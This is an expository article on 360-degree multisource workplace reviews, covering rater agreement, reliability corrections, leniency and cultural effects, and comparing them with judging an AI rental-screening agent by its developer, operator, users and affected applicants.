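# Combining Operators', Users' and Third Parties' Judgments of AI: Lessons from 360-Degree Workplace Reviews

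## Workplace reviews by several groups, and the groups around an AI system

A 360-degree review is an appraisal of one person by several groups who deal with that person at work, usually supervisors, peers and subordinates, together with the person's own assessment. Researchers also call it multisource rating or multisource feedback. The person under review is the ratee, and a rater's group, defined by its relation to the ratee, is the rater source. Organizations adopted the method because a boss sees only part of what an employee does, and other people see other parts. AI systems raise a similar difficulty. The business that deploys a system, the person who types to it and the person whose application it turns down can experience the same behavior quite differently, and it is not obvious whose judgment to trust or how to combine their judgments. Industrial psychologists have studied this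 problem in workplace reviews for decades.

### Who rates whom, and on what

*360-Degree Assessment*, published by the US Office of Personnel Management in 1997, describes what each group can and cannot see. Supervisors may have the broadest view of what a job requires, and they have the authority to redesign the work. But supervisors who work in another building or have a very large staff may know little about how any one employee performs. Peers judge a colleague's conduct well but results less well. Subordinates can say how a manager treats people, but not much about the manager's own technical assignments. Self-ratings are most valuable when the supervisor cannot easily watch the work.

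OPM's guide advises agencies to ask customers about a team or office rather than an individual employee, because customers judge products and services better than the process behind them and often do not know which regulations, policies and resources limit an employee's choices. The exceptions are senior officials directly accountable for customer satisfaction and staff in key front-line jobs. The guide also sets conditions for ratings by subordinates. Most programs require subordinates to have worked under the manager for at least a year, and if fewer than four respond, the manager should not see even their average rating, since people who fear reprisal will not respond or will give flattering ratings.

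Raters fill in a questionnaire with numerical scores. Fleenor, Taylor and Chappelow (2020), in *Leveraging the Impact of 360-Degree Feedback*, give "Brings up ideas about the future of the organization" as a typical item. A form may have 30 or 40 such items under about nine headings. Bracken, Rose and Church (2016), in *The Evolution and Devolution of 360° Feedback*, insist that every item describe behavior a coworker can observe. They reject items built on verbs such as "understands" or "believes", because raters cannot see a leader's thoughts, and they would also leave out task results, which many raters never witness. They also require a report that shows each group's scores separately, so that the ratee can compare peers' ratings with subordinates'.

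### How the practice spread, and what organizations use it for

*History and Development of Multisource Feedback as a Methodology* (Hedge, Borman and Birkeland, 2001) traces multisource feedback back to 1920 and dates its modern form to a 1967 article by Lawler on collecting ratings of several traits from several raters. By 1978, enough questionnaires were in use for the Center for Creative Leadership, a leadership-training institute, to publish a review of 24 of them. The consultants Edwards and Ewen coined the name "360° Feedback" in the mid-1980s and registered it as a trademark, which other writers soon ignored.

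Cheap computing drove much of the further spread of 360-degree reviews. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, as Bracken and colleagues recount, a manager handed out 20 or so paper forms with postage-paid envelopes, and a service bureau scanned the replies and compiled a report. The internet removed most of that labor in the early 2000s, and typical response rates rose from about 60% to 90% or more. The Army Management Engineering College in Illinois, which cut its layers of management in 1992, was one of the first federal agencies to adopt the method, according to OPM's *360-Degree Appraisal*. Britain and Canada now use forms of it in certifying physicians, and it is common in medical training. Hennel, Lahner and colleagues (2025) analyzed 75 such reviews in *Multisource feedback in residency training*. Each young doctor received 12 to 15 ratings from other people and supplied one self-rating.

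Organizations use the results in two ways. In a developmental review, the person reviewed receives the report, often with a coach, and decides what to work on. The Center for Creative Leadership has long held that the feedback belongs to the recipient alone. In an evaluative review, the employer uses the scores in decisions about pay, promotion or dismissal. The share of companies that used 360-degree results in performance management rose from 27% in 2003 to 48% in 2013, while at least 36% used them only for development. These figures come from surveys by 3D Group, a consultancy that sells such reviews and whose founder co-wrote the Bracken article, so they probably describe firms that already favored the method.

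In practice, it is hard to keep reviews for development separate from reviews for appraisal. *360 Feedback*, a handbook page from the software company GitLab last changed in October 2025, tells managers to choose three to five raters, to pass on their comments anonymously and not to treat the exercise as a performance management tool. Yet it also describes the exercise as part of performance review and talent assessment, timed to come just before the mid-year and year-end check-ins. The University of Oregon explicitly allows supervisors to use a 360-degree review in an annual appraisal or during probation. Bracken and colleagues doubt that a review inside an organization is ever "development only", because deciding who gets further training is already a decision about careers. They prefer an employer to announce the purpose and then keep to it. PepsiCo did so in 2008, when it introduced ratings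 of managers by their direct reports. In the first year only the managers saw the results, and from 2009 the scores counted toward performance ratings, for about 10,000 managers a year. The announcement matters because raters who know that a colleague's pay depends on their answers may answer differently.

### The terms in which researchers compare ratings

Research on these reviews uses a handful of statistical terms, and small invented examples are enough to fix them.

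A **correlation** measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose one subordinate gives four managers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another gives the same managers 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is 1, the maximum, even though the second subordinate scores every manager one point lower. A correlation reflects the order of the scores and the relative gaps between them, but not whether one rater gives lower scores overall.

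To compare levels, researchers express a gap in **standard deviations**, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds lie within one standard deviation of the average. If managers at a firm average 3.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a year later they average 3.9, the gain is 0.1 divided by 0.5, or 0.2 standard deviations, usually written d = 0.2. The average manager in the second year would then score higher than about 58% of the first year's managers, compared with 50% if nothing had changed.

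**Interrater reliability** is the correlation between two raters' scores of the same ratees, and it indicates how repeatable one rater's score is. Suppose one peer scores five colleagues 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a second peer scores them, in the same order, 3, 1, 4, 2 and 5. The reliability is 0.5. The peers agree on who is best but give the other four different scores, so an employer who asked only the second peer would rank the colleagues differently from one who asked only the first.

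**Leniency** is a tendency to give higher ratings than the behavior warrants, and severity is the opposite. A rater who gives 4, 4 and 5 to three people whose conduct deserves 3, 3 and 4 is lenient by one point. In most workplaces, though, nobody knows the true scores. In the earlier example of two subordinates whose ratings differ by a point, we can't tell from the ratings alone whether the first is lenient or the second severe.

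**Halo** is a rater's failure to distinguish between a person's different qualities. A manager may merit 5 for planning, 2 for fairness and 3 for clarity, but a rater who simply likes the manager gives 4 for all three. Uniform scores only suggest halo, because some managers really are equally good at everything on the form.

### Whether the reviews improve performance

In a 2022 press release, 3D Group reported that only 5% of the companies in its survey had formally analyzed the return on their 360-degree programs, while 78% of chief executives supported them. Industry Today's *360 Feedback is a Key Defense in the War for Talent* (2022), which carried the release, presented the low figure as a sign of confidence.

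The academic evidence is less encouraging. Smither, London and Reilly (2005), in *Does Performance Improve Following Multisource Feedback?*, pooled 24 longitudinal studies that compared ratings of the same people before and after feedback. Ratings by supervisors, peers and subordinates rose over time, but the gains were generally small. They also argued that some recipients are much more likely to improve than others, depending on factors such as their attitude to feedback and their readiness to change. A dissertation by Baldwin (2012) followed 5,128 people through four rounds of feedback over three years and found even less change on average, with the strongest improvement among novices and people who started with low scores. Some of the improvement among low scorers is likely to be regression to the mean, because people who score unusually low once, partly by bad luck, tend to score closer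 to average the next time whether or not the feedback helped.

Another weakness of these before-and-after studies is that they measure performance by later ratings, so a rise may reflect a change in the raters as well as in the ratee. A field experiment by Cai and Wang (2023), *Improving Management Through Worker Evaluations*, avoids both problems. At a Chinese car plant, they randomly divided 76 production teams, with 1,250 workers, into two halves. In one half, workers anonymously scored their manager every month from 1 to 5 on organization, adaptability, fairness, openness to suggestions and empathy. For the first six of the eight months, the scores could affect up to 4% of the manager's pay. Workers in those teams were 6.2 percentage points less likely to quit, and the teams' attainment of their production and quality targets rose by 2.3%, according to J-PAL's summary, *Worker Evaluations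 of Managers and Productivity in China*. Managers criticized less and encouraged more, and the improvement outlasted both the bonus and the scoring. Since many managers seem hardly to have noticed the effect on their pay, Cai and Wang attribute the change mainly to learning. This is much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, though it comes from one plant and covers only ratings by subordinates.

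Feedback in general has a larger average effect on performance than studies of 360-degree reviews suggest, but the effect varies widely. An evidence summary by CEBMa, a center for evidence-based management, cites a 1996 analysis by Kluger and DeNisi of 131 controlled studies, which found an average effect of d = 0.41. In some situations, feedback did nothing or made performance worse. *PROTOCOL: Multisource Feedback and Work Performance* (2026), the published plan for a new systematic review, starts from the premise that there is no consensus on whether multisource feedback predicts better performance. It names nine conditions that may explain the mixed results, including the number of rating groups, the purpose of the review and what happens afterward.

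### Developer, operator, user and affected third party

Suppose a landlord with several hundred apartments sets up an AI agent to screen rental applications and write to the applicants. The technology company that trained the underlying model is the **developer**. The landlord is the **operator**, who built the service on that model and instructed the agent to turn down anyone whose income is below three times the rent. A **user** is a person who interacts with the system directly, such as a leasing office clerk who asks the agent each morning for a ranked list and corrects its draft letters. An **affected third party** is a person who is affected by the agent's behavior but neither deployed nor used it, such as an applicant who filled in a web form and received a rejection, or the applicant's former landlord, whose reference the agent misread.

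The labels describe roles in an exchange, and a person's role can change. If the applicant writes back to contest the rejection and the agent replies, the applicant becomes a user, although not by choice, because they are now interacting with the agent directly. If the landlord bought the agent ready-made from a software firm that wrote most of its instructions, the landlord and the firm share the operator's role.

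Developers draw similar distinctions. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, a summary of the document describing how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists three "principals" whose wishes the model must take into account: Anthropic, the operators who build on its programming interface, and the end users. The rejected applicant is not among them. The full document's chapter *Understanding Principals* gives Anthropic the most authority.

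### How the two sets of roles line up

| Workplace rater | Nearest counterpart for an AI system | In the landlord's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ratee | The system's own assessment | The agent grades its letters |
| Peers | Other AI models | A second model grades the same letters |
| Supervisors | Developer and operator | The developer's tests; the landlord's checks on a sample of decisions |
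| Customers, and in part subordinates | Users | The leasing clerk |
| No standard counterpart | Affected third parties | The rejected applicant |

Of the workplace groups, supervisors most closely match the developers and operators of an AI system. A developer can retrain the model and an operator can rewrite its instructions, much as a manager can redesign a job. Both also share a weakness that OPM saw in remote supervisors, which is that they see little of the work they judge. A landlord who reads 20 letters out of 3,000, for example, has little basis for a score. Unlike most supervisors, though, the operator is also the developer's paying customer.

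Users are harder to match to a single workplace group because they resemble both customers and subordinates. Like customers, they see the output but often not the constraints behind it. A clerk annoyed that the agent keeps rejecting nurses on short contracts may give the model a low rating when the cause is the landlord's income rule. OPM's solution is to have customers rate the office rather than the employee. Here, that would mean asking users about the whole service and having someone else work out how much of the fault lies with the model. Like subordinates, users experience firsthand how the ratee treats people, but they also give it orders and have little reason to fear retaliation from it. Any fear they have is of the people behind the system. The clerk may not want to criticize the employer's purchase, and an applicant still hoping for an apartment may keep quiet.

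Workplace reviews offer almost no precedent for collecting judgments from affected third parties. Bracken and colleagues accept customers, suppliers and contractors as raters but exclude people, such as friends and relatives, whose dealings with the ratee are not almost entirely about work. Factories do not ask nearby residents to rate shift managers. The closest case is probably in medicine, where some feedback programs for physicians collect ratings from patients' families, though the families have usually met the physician.

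Across the whole comparison, reviews of AI systems differ from workplace reviews in how well raters know their subject and how many raters there are. A subordinate commonly needs a year under a manager before rating that manager, while a user may judge an AI system from a single conversation, and an applicant from a single letter. A manager has perhaps a dozen raters who each know a good deal, while a widely used model serves millions of people who each know very little. Those people also meet the model under different instructions, so the landlord's clerk and a schoolchild with a homework helper may be rating the same model without having seen the same behavior. Averaging many ratings cancels out the quirks of individual raters but does not correct a mistake they share. If no clerk can tell that the agent misreads foreign credit records, the average of a million clerks' scores will be very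 precise but will not reflect that fault.

Managers and AI models also differ in how they can respond to ratings. A manager can dispute the feedback or ignore it. Bracken and colleagues mention a large corporation where 27% of the more than 4,000 managers in the program did not even download their reports. A model has no such choice, and its developer can use the ratings as training data to adjust it toward whatever earned high scores. This makes it hard to separate reviewing for development from reviewing for reward at all. It also means that an error in the ratings, which a manager may recognize as wrong, can become part of how the next version of the model behaves toward everyone.

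## How closely rating groups agree

People who rate the same employee from different positions agree only moderately, and employees' ratings of themselves match other people's least well. In a 1988 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many earlier studies, Harris and Schaubroeck found a correlation of .62 between peers' and supervisors' ratings. Self-ratings correlated at .35 with supervisors' ratings and .36 with peers'. In 1997, Conway and Huffcutt also included subordinates' ratings and reported much lower correlations: .34 between supervisors and peers, .22 between subordinates and either group, and .14 to .22 between self-ratings and anyone else's.

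Much of the gap between the two sets of figures comes from how the researchers calculated them. Harris and Schaubroeck corrected their correlations to estimate how well the groups would agree if individual raters' scores contained no random noise, while Conway and Huffcutt reported the correlations as observed. Heidemeier and Moser's *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (2009) gives both versions for self-ratings and supervisors' ratings, from 115 samples with 37,752 people. The observed correlation is .22 and the corrected one is .34, so the two older analyses had found nearly the same level of agreement between these two groups.

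Newer data look similar. *Evaluating a Novel Method of Scoring Multirater Assessments of Leader Competencies* (Furr, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) covers reviews of 13,867 leaders who attended programs at the Center for Creative Leadership between 2018 and 2022. On a three-item scale of decisiveness, the boss's score correlated at about .37 with the peers' average and .27 with the direct reports' average. The peers' and direct reports' averages correlated at .37, and self-ratings correlated at .21 to .24 with each other group's ratings. The leaders picked their own raters, which may have affected these correlations.

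An observed correlation of .34 is weaker than it may sound. If scores follow a bell curve, a manager whom a peer rates in the top half has about a 61% chance of also being in the supervisor's top half, compared with 50% if the two ratings were unrelated. With a correlation of .62, the chance would be 71%.

### Agreement within a group

A low correlation between peers' and supervisors' ratings does not necessarily reflect a difference in perspective, because peers do not agree closely with one another either. Conway and Huffcutt found an interrater reliability of .30 for two subordinates of the same manager, .37 for two peers and .50 for two supervisors. One peer's scores resemble another peer's (.37) only slightly more than they resemble a supervisor's (.34).

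Individual raters are much more consistent with themselves than with one another. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, found that agreement between raters was lower than a single rater's consistency on every aspect of performance they examined. For supervisors' ratings of overall performance, two raters correlated at .52, while the same supervisor's ratings on two occasions correlated at .81. Most of the disagreement between two supervisors is therefore a stable difference of opinion rather than carelessness on a particular day. Similarly, if a leasing clerk scores an AI screening agent's letters the same way every week, the landlord knows that the clerk is consistent, but not whether a second clerk would give similar scores.

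The .52 for supervisors was the standard figure for more than two decades, but it now looks too low. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (Zhou et al., 2024) pooled 132 samples and found .65 overall, with .57 for managerial jobs and .68 for nonmanagerial ones. The increase seems to come from which studies the researchers included and how they weighted them, and probably not from supervisors becoming better judges.

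One 1990 study by Rothstein supplied about three quarters of the people behind the .52 estimate, as Salgado and Moscoso (2019) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*. Rothstein's study covered 9,975 people at 79 companies. Meta-analysts usually weight each study by its sample size, so a study that large determines the result almost alone. In Salgado and Moscoso's own collection of 219 samples, the average reliability is .56 when samples are weighted by size and .63 when they are weighted equally. Zhou and colleagues used a weighting method that accounts for both sample size and differences between studies, which keeps the largest studies from dominating. The people rated in Rothstein's study were also supervisors themselves. The 2024 analysis found lower reliability for managerial jobs, which suggests that this lowered the old estimate further.

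The other problem was the choice of second rater. In Rothstein's study, one rater was the employee's direct manager and the other was somebody else in a good position to judge. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, argue that such pairs understate how repeatable a direct supervisor's rating is, because a more senior leader sees less of the employee's work, or different parts of it. Some of the disagreement therefore reflects what each rater could observe. When they kept only the 22 samples in which both raters directly supervised the employee, the average reliability was .65. This matches the figure from the 132 samples, although the two analyses may well share some studies.

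Zhou and colleagues recommend using figures specific to the job or organization rather than any single average. For 360-degree reviews, which mostly concern managers, .57 is a better guide than .65. The figure also varies with the purpose of the rating. Speer and colleagues found .67 for ratings that researchers collected for a study and .60 for ratings that organizations made in their ordinary operations. Salgado and Moscoso found a wider gap, with .61 for research and .45 for administrative decisions such as promotion, but the .45 comes from only 18 samples and rises to .55 when each sample counts equally.

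Reliability also depends on how much the people being rated differ. Two raters can agree more easily on how to rank a varied group than a group of near-equals, and employers tend to narrow the range by dismissing their worst performers and promoting their best out of the job. After adjusting Rothstein's data for this narrowing, Salgado and Moscoso put the reliability at .64 to .69. Comparisons of AI models should show the same effect. Users may agree less when all the models are good than when one is weak, even though they judge equally well in both cases.

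### Correcting for unreliability

Disagreement within groups limits how closely two groups can appear to agree. Even if peers as a group and supervisors as a group held exactly the same view of every employee, one peer's scores and one supervisor's scores would not correlate at 1, because individual raters would still differ from their group. The highest correlation they could reach is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With Conway and Huffcutt's values, that is √(.37 × .50), or .43.

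To correct a correlation for unreliability, researchers divide it by this ceiling:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of group A × reliability of group B)

Applied to Conway and Huffcutt's figures, the formula gives these results:

| Pair | Observed | Ceiling | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor and peer | .34 | .43 | .79 |
| Peer and subordinate | .22 | .33 | .66 |
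| Supervisor and subordinate | .22 | .39 | .57 |

Because of the correction, .34 and .62 can represent similar levels of agreement. If the reliability in both groups were .55, the ceiling would also be .55, and an observed .34 would be corrected to .62. The two meta-analyses pooled different sets of studies, so their results need not match exactly, but they are much closer than they appear before correction. Subordinates' ratings have an observed correlation of .22 with both peers' and supervisors' ratings, but after correction they correlate more strongly with peers' ratings.

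The accuracy of a corrected correlation depends on the reliabilities used to calculate it. If the reliability for supervisors is .65 instead of .50, the ceiling on the correlation between supervisors and peers rises to .49, and the corrected correlation falls from .79 to .69. This calculation is rough because it mixes numbers from different collections of studies, but the direction is clear. The more closely supervisors agree among themselves, the more of their disagreement with peers must come from a real difference between the groups rather than noise.

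Self-ratings are hard to correct for noise because nobody else can supply a second self-rating. Researchers instead use another measure of reliability, such as how consistently a person answers similar questions. Heidemeier and Moser's correction raises the correlation between self-ratings and supervisor ratings from .22 to .34. This implies that noise would limit the observed correlation to about .65 even if the two views matched perfectly, which is the limit produced by a reliability of .52 for supervisors and .80 for self-ratings. Noise therefore accounts for only a small part of the gap between employees and their bosses, whose views of the same work are only loosely related even after the correction.

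The corrected correlation is the right one for judging whether two groups see a person the same way. An employer about to act on one boss's score and one peer's score has to rely on the observed correlation, because those scores still contain noise.

### Agreement depends on what people rate

Peers and supervisors agree much more about some aspects of performance than others. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2002), in *The moderating influence of job performance dimensions on convergence*, pooled correlations between the two groups' ratings of each aspect and corrected them for noise from individual raters. They found complete convergence for overall performance, productivity, effort, job knowledge, quality and leadership, meaning that peers and supervisors were rating the same thing. They did not find it for administrative competence, interpersonal competence, or compliance with authority.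 The last two may be exceptions because a person can treat a boss and a colleague quite differently.

Complete convergence on overall performance is a stronger result than the .79 in the table. It comes from different studies and reliabilities, and the correction is very sensitive to its inputs, so it is not surprising that the two results differ. The newer, higher reliabilities for supervisors make complete convergence harder to defend. There is a separate dispute over whether the remaining difference between groups is bias or useful information.

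In the 2002 analysis, low correlations between peers and supervisors were more strongly associated with how hard a quality was to rate than with any difference in what the two groups had in mind. This finding depends less on the correction. Some qualities are hard for anyone to rate, so two peers disagree about them as much as a peer and a supervisor do. Salgado and Moscoso likewise found that supervisors agreed best on overall performance. In ratings collected for research, reliability was .61 for overall performance, .56 for contributions to the social and psychological environment at work, and .52 for the core tasks of the job. Heidemeier and Moser found that agreement between self-ratings and supervisors' ratings varied mainly with the type of position and with whether the form used nonjudgmental indicators of performance.

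For AI systems, this is a reason not to use a single figure for how well operators, users and third parties agree. A clerk, the landlord and the applicant could all check the same document to see whether the landlord's agent copied the applicant's income correctly. If their scores differ, somebody has probably made a mistake. Judging whether the rejection letter was respectful is more like judging interpersonal competence, where groups can still disagree after every source of noise is removed.

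### How many raters a reliable average needs

Organizations cope with noisy raters by averaging several of them. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliable the average will be. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For six subordinates at .30, the top of the fraction is 6 × .30 = 1.8 and the bottom is 1 + 5 × .30 = 2.5, so the reliability of their average is .72. Five subordinates would reach only .68. Taking .70 as the target, the numbers needed are:

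| Group | One rater's reliability | Raters needed | Reliability of their average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subordinates | .30 | 6 | .72 |
| Peers | .37 | 4 | .70 |
| Supervisors, 1997 estimate | .50 | 3 | .75 |
| Supervisors, 2024 estimate | .65 | 2 | .79 |

Few employees have more than one direct supervisor. The leaders in Furr and colleagues' data had on average about one boss, four peers and four direct reports each. At the 1997 values, the reliability would be .50 for the boss's score, .70 for the peers' average and .63 for the direct reports' average. A single supervisor is more reliable than a single peer or subordinate, but the supervisor's score in a feedback report is often the least reliable because it usually comes from one person. The federal minimum of four subordinates also gives a reliability below .70.

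A longer questionnaire is a poor substitute for more raters. Extra questions make one rater's total score more consistent, but they only record the same person's opinion repeatedly. In Salgado and Moscoso's research samples, two supervisors agreed on overall performance about equally well whether they answered one question (.62) or several (.61).

### Large numbers of user ratings

The Spearman-Brown formula looks very favorable to AI systems, which can have thousands or millions of users. Suppose many companies use the landlord's agent, and their clerks score the same set of letters. Even if one clerk's scores had a reliability of only .05, far below that of any workplace group, the average of 45 clerks' scores would have a reliability of .70, and the average of 1,000 would reach .98.

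Interrater reliability is a correlation across ratees, which here are the letters, so at least two people must score each letter. Most services ask users to rate only their own conversations, which nobody else sees. Those ratings can't be used to measure directly how far users agree, however many are collected. An operator can measure agreement with little effort by showing the same 50 letters to several clerks.

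The more serious limit is that the formula counts everything the raters share as signal, including shared mistakes, which averaging cannot remove. Suppose 3% of the variation in one clerk's scores reflects the quality of the letters, 2% reflects a preference for short letters that every clerk has because they are quicker to check, and the other 95% is individual. (Assume for simplicity that length is unrelated to quality.) The reliability is still .05, because both the 3% and the 2% contribute to agreement between clerks. Averaging the scores of 1,000 clerks removes almost all the individual variation, and about 59% of the variation in the average reflects quality. Adding more clerks cannot raise that share above 60%.

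The landlord could not detect the problem from the clerks' scores alone. If the landlord split the 1,000 clerks at random into two halves, the halves' average scores would correlate at about .96, because both halves like short letters. The landlord could detect this shared preference by comparing the scores with an outside standard, such as whether applicants understood why the agent had turned them down, or with ratings from a group that does not share the preference.

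With enough raters in each group, comparing groups is simpler than it is in a workplace. When both averages have reliabilities near 1, the ceiling on their correlation is also near 1, and the correction changes almost nothing. If the average ratings from 1,000 clerks and 1,000 applicants correlated at only .40 across the same letters, individual noise could not explain the low correlation, though it might with four peers and one boss. The clerks and applicants would be noticing different things in the letters or wanting different things from them.

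## Which groups give higher ratings, and why

Employees usually rate themselves higher than their bosses rate them. In Harris and Schaubroeck's 1988 meta-analysis, self-ratings averaged .70 standard deviations above supervisors' ratings and .28 above peers', differences that correlations don't measure. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of .70 puts the average self-rating above about 76% of supervisors' ratings.

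Heidemeier and Moser's newer meta-analysis, *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, found a smaller gap. In 89 Western samples with 35,417 people, self-ratings were 0.32 standard deviations above supervisors' ratings, or 0.49 after correction for noise, which spreads scores out and so shrinks the gap as measured in standard deviations. The gap also varied with the setting, the format of the rating scale and the content of the questions, so an employer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every self-rating.

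Part of the gap may come from bosses rating harshly rather than employees overrating themselves. In two large sets of 360-degree reviews, people rated themselves about the same as their colleagues rated them, or lower. Atwater, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Are Cultural Characteristics Associated With the Relationship Between Self and Others' Ratings of Leadership?*, analyzed reviews of 964 managers in 21 countries on a five-point scale. The managers gave themselves 3.84 on average, while their peers gave them 3.83 and their subordinates 3.89. McNeal (2019), in *The Effects of Rater Performance and Perspective on Rating Leniency*, studied a multinational health care company, where employees who both gave and received ratings gave themselves 3.95 on average and received 4.06 from others. Both programs were mainly for developing managers, so participants had less reason to promote themselves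 than an employee arguing for a raise.

Outside work, people do tend to overrate themselves. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019) pooled 291 samples with more than 950,000 participants and found that people placed themselves 0.78 standard deviations above their average peer. The tendency was stronger for personality traits than for abilities, so self-ratings may be more inflated on a review form that asks about character than on one that asks about skills.

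### Modesty and national culture

In the best-known exception, from Taiwan, employees rated themselves lower than their bosses did. *Cultural Relativity in Action* (Farh, Dobbins and Cheng, 1991) compared the ratings of 982 pairs of employees and bosses in nine organizations, and found this modesty about equally strong among men and women and across ages and levels of education. It also compared its averages with those of earlier American studies. The pattern was reversed because Taiwanese employees rated themselves lower than American employees did, not because their bosses were unusually generous.

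Later studies found that the pattern was not general. In *Modesty Bias in Self-Ratings of Performance*, Yu and Murphy (1993) repeated the study at several organizations in mainland China and found that employees rated themselves higher than their supervisors or peers did, as in the West. They concluded that broad cultural differences could not explain the Taiwanese result. In *Asian Variability in Performance Rating Modesty and Leniency Bias*, Barron and Sackett (2008) examined data from six Asian countries and found that Japanese managers rated themselves lower than others rated them, while managers in India and China showed much the same pattern as Western managers.

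Cho, Hu and Berry (2023), in *A Matter of When, Not Whether*, pooled 40 studies from mainland China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. On average, employees rated themselves higher than their supervisors rated them. But when researchers had collected the ratings for a study, the two averages did not differ.

This exception helps reconcile the workplace results with general psychology. Heine and Hamamura (2007) pooled studies of self-enhancement, the tendency to see oneself in an overly favorable light, and found a strong bias among Westerners (d = .87) and none among East Asians (d = −.01). Perhaps East Asian employees have a fairly modest view of themselves but rate themselves higher when an employer will act on the ratings. This explanation would fit both meta-analyses, though neither tested it.

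Culture also affects how people rate others. These are some of the averages that Atwater and colleagues report:

| Country or territory | Self | Peers | Subordinates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austria | 3.85 | 3.75 | 4.09 |
| Hong Kong | 4.04 | 3.90 | 3.71 |
| Mainland China | 3.85 | 3.69 | 3.79 |
| Netherlands | 3.78 | 3.70 | 3.63 |
| Poland | 3.59 | 3.69 | 3.90 |
| United States | 3.87 | 3.93 | 4.00 |

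Among the 21 places, managers rated themselves highest in Hong Kong and lowest in Poland. Subordinates gave the highest scores in Austria and Poland and the lowest in Hong Kong and the Netherlands. Some places contributed as few as 10 managers, so the figures for each place are rough.

Across the 21 places, self-ratings and subordinates' ratings were higher where the culture was more individualist, and peers' ratings probably were too. Each extra point on a seven-point index of individualism was associated with ratings about 0.11 points higher from people rating themselves, 0.10 from peers and 0.07 from subordinates. Because the index reflects matters such as whether leaders encourage loyalty to the group at the expense of personal goals, Sweden scores as the least individualist country and Italy as the most, so the pattern is not simply a contrast between East and West. Only about a tenth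 of the variation in ratings was between countries.

### Subordinates, peers and superiors

*Rating Leniency and Halo in Multisource Feedback Ratings* (Ng, Koh and colleagues, 2011) compared ratings of 172 military officers by 1,447 superiors, peers and subordinates, or about eight raters per officer. The ratings were meant to help the officers develop. On average, subordinates rated officers 0.26 scale points higher than superiors did, and peers rated them 0.11 points higher than superiors did. The ratings had a standard deviation of 0.77, so the gaps were about 0.34 and 0.14 standard deviations.

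Earlier studies had often found no difference between these groups, and some may have been too small to detect one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap of 0.14 standard deviations between peers and superiors, a study needs nearly 800 independent ratings from each group. It needs fewer than 140 from each to detect the gap of 0.34 between subordinates and superiors. A smaller study could therefore easily miss the first gap and still detect the second. Differences between organizations could also matter, since members of an army have stronger reasons than most employees to be careful about what they say about a superior.

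The health care company in McNeal's dissertation provides a much larger civilian sample, with 121,038 ratings of 11,299 employees. McNeal scored each rater's generosity by how far their rating of an employee was above or below the average rating from that employee's other raters. As among the officers, direct reports were the most generous, followed by peers and then managers. With other rater characteristics held constant, managers scored 0.22 below direct reports and peers 0.15 below. McNeal does not state the unit, but the other figures in the analysis imply standard deviations, which would make the gaps about 0.11 and 0.08 points on the five-point scale.

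Gaps of this size are small compared with the differences between individuals. At the company, a rater's group explained less than 1% of the variation in generosity. About a third of the variation lay between individual raters, meaning that people who rated several colleagues tended to be consistently generous or consistently severe. These results are compatible with a gap between groups, because two equally large groups whose averages are 0.2 standard deviations apart overlap almost completely, and the gap accounts for only about 1% of the variation in their combined scores.

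The gap between groups matters more as the number of raters grows. In McNeal's data, individual generosity had a standard deviation of 0.50 points. When five people rate a manager, chance differences in their generosity move the average by about 0.22 points, twice the 0.11-point gap between direct reports and managers. With 1,000 raters, those differences would move the average by less than 0.02 points, but the gap between groups would not shrink. A company comparing thousands of users with thousands of third parties therefore can't ignore a gap of this size, though a workplace often can.

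### Helping the ratee and avoiding trouble

Ng and colleagues explain the order of the groups by raters' motives. A rater may give an officer a higher score than the rater thinks is deserved, either to help the officer or to avoid the trouble that a low score could cause. Subordinates have strong reasons to do both. Their own assignments and assessments depend on the officer, and an officer who recognizes who complained can make that person's life unpleasant. Peers have less to fear but still need one another's cooperation, and superiors depend on the officer least.

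Two findings fit the idea that subordinates give high ratings to avoid trouble with a superior. Subordinates who defer to rank, as measured by their acceptance of large differences in power, tended more strongly to rate high, and the same attitude had less effect on the ratings peers and superiors gave. But people who defer to rank may also sincerely admire those who hold it, in which case their high ratings are honest opinions.

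How much a rater liked the officer also strongly predicted the rating. Raters may favor their friends, or good officers may be better liked, in which case removing the effect of liking would also remove some real differences in performance. A comparison by Varma, Pichler and Srinivas (2005), which McNeal reviews, comes closer to separating the two explanations. Supervisors in India inflated the ratings of low performers they liked, whereas liking was largely unrelated to the ratings given by supervisors in the United States.

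Supervisors' lower ratings are not a neutral baseline, because supervisors have their own reasons to inflate scores. The reasons McNeal collects from earlier work include not wanting to damage an employee's pay or career and dreading the employee's reaction. Poor ratings for a team can also reflect badly on its supervisor. And a supervisor who assumes that other supervisors inflate their scores may do the same, because an accurate 3 looks like a failing score when other employees get 4s.

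Personality affects how strongly a rater feels these pressures. McNeal cites Harari and colleagues' 2015 meta-analysis of 21 studies, in which agreeable raters gave higher ratings (corrected correlation .25). Conscientious raters were, if anything, slightly more generous (.10), although researchers had expected them to be stricter. The link with conscientiousness disappeared once the analysis took other traits into account.

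### Ratings that affect pay and promotion

If raters adjust their scores to help people or stay out of trouble, the scores should rise when more depends on them. Taylor and Wherry predicted this in 1951, and for decades about half of the studies supported the prediction. Jawahar and Williams (1997), in *Where all the Children are Above Average*, pooled 22 studies covering 57,775 ratees or raters. Ratings for administrative purposes, such as raises and promotions, were one third of a standard deviation higher than ratings for research or development, which puts the average administrative rating above about 63% of the others.

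The gap was larger in field settings than in laboratories, and larger when practicing managers rated real subordinates. This supports the view that raters' motives explain the gap, because a student scoring a fictional employee has nobody to help and no reaction to fear, even if the instructions mention a promotion. Laboratory studies are therefore likely to understate how much a real employer's ratings will rise.

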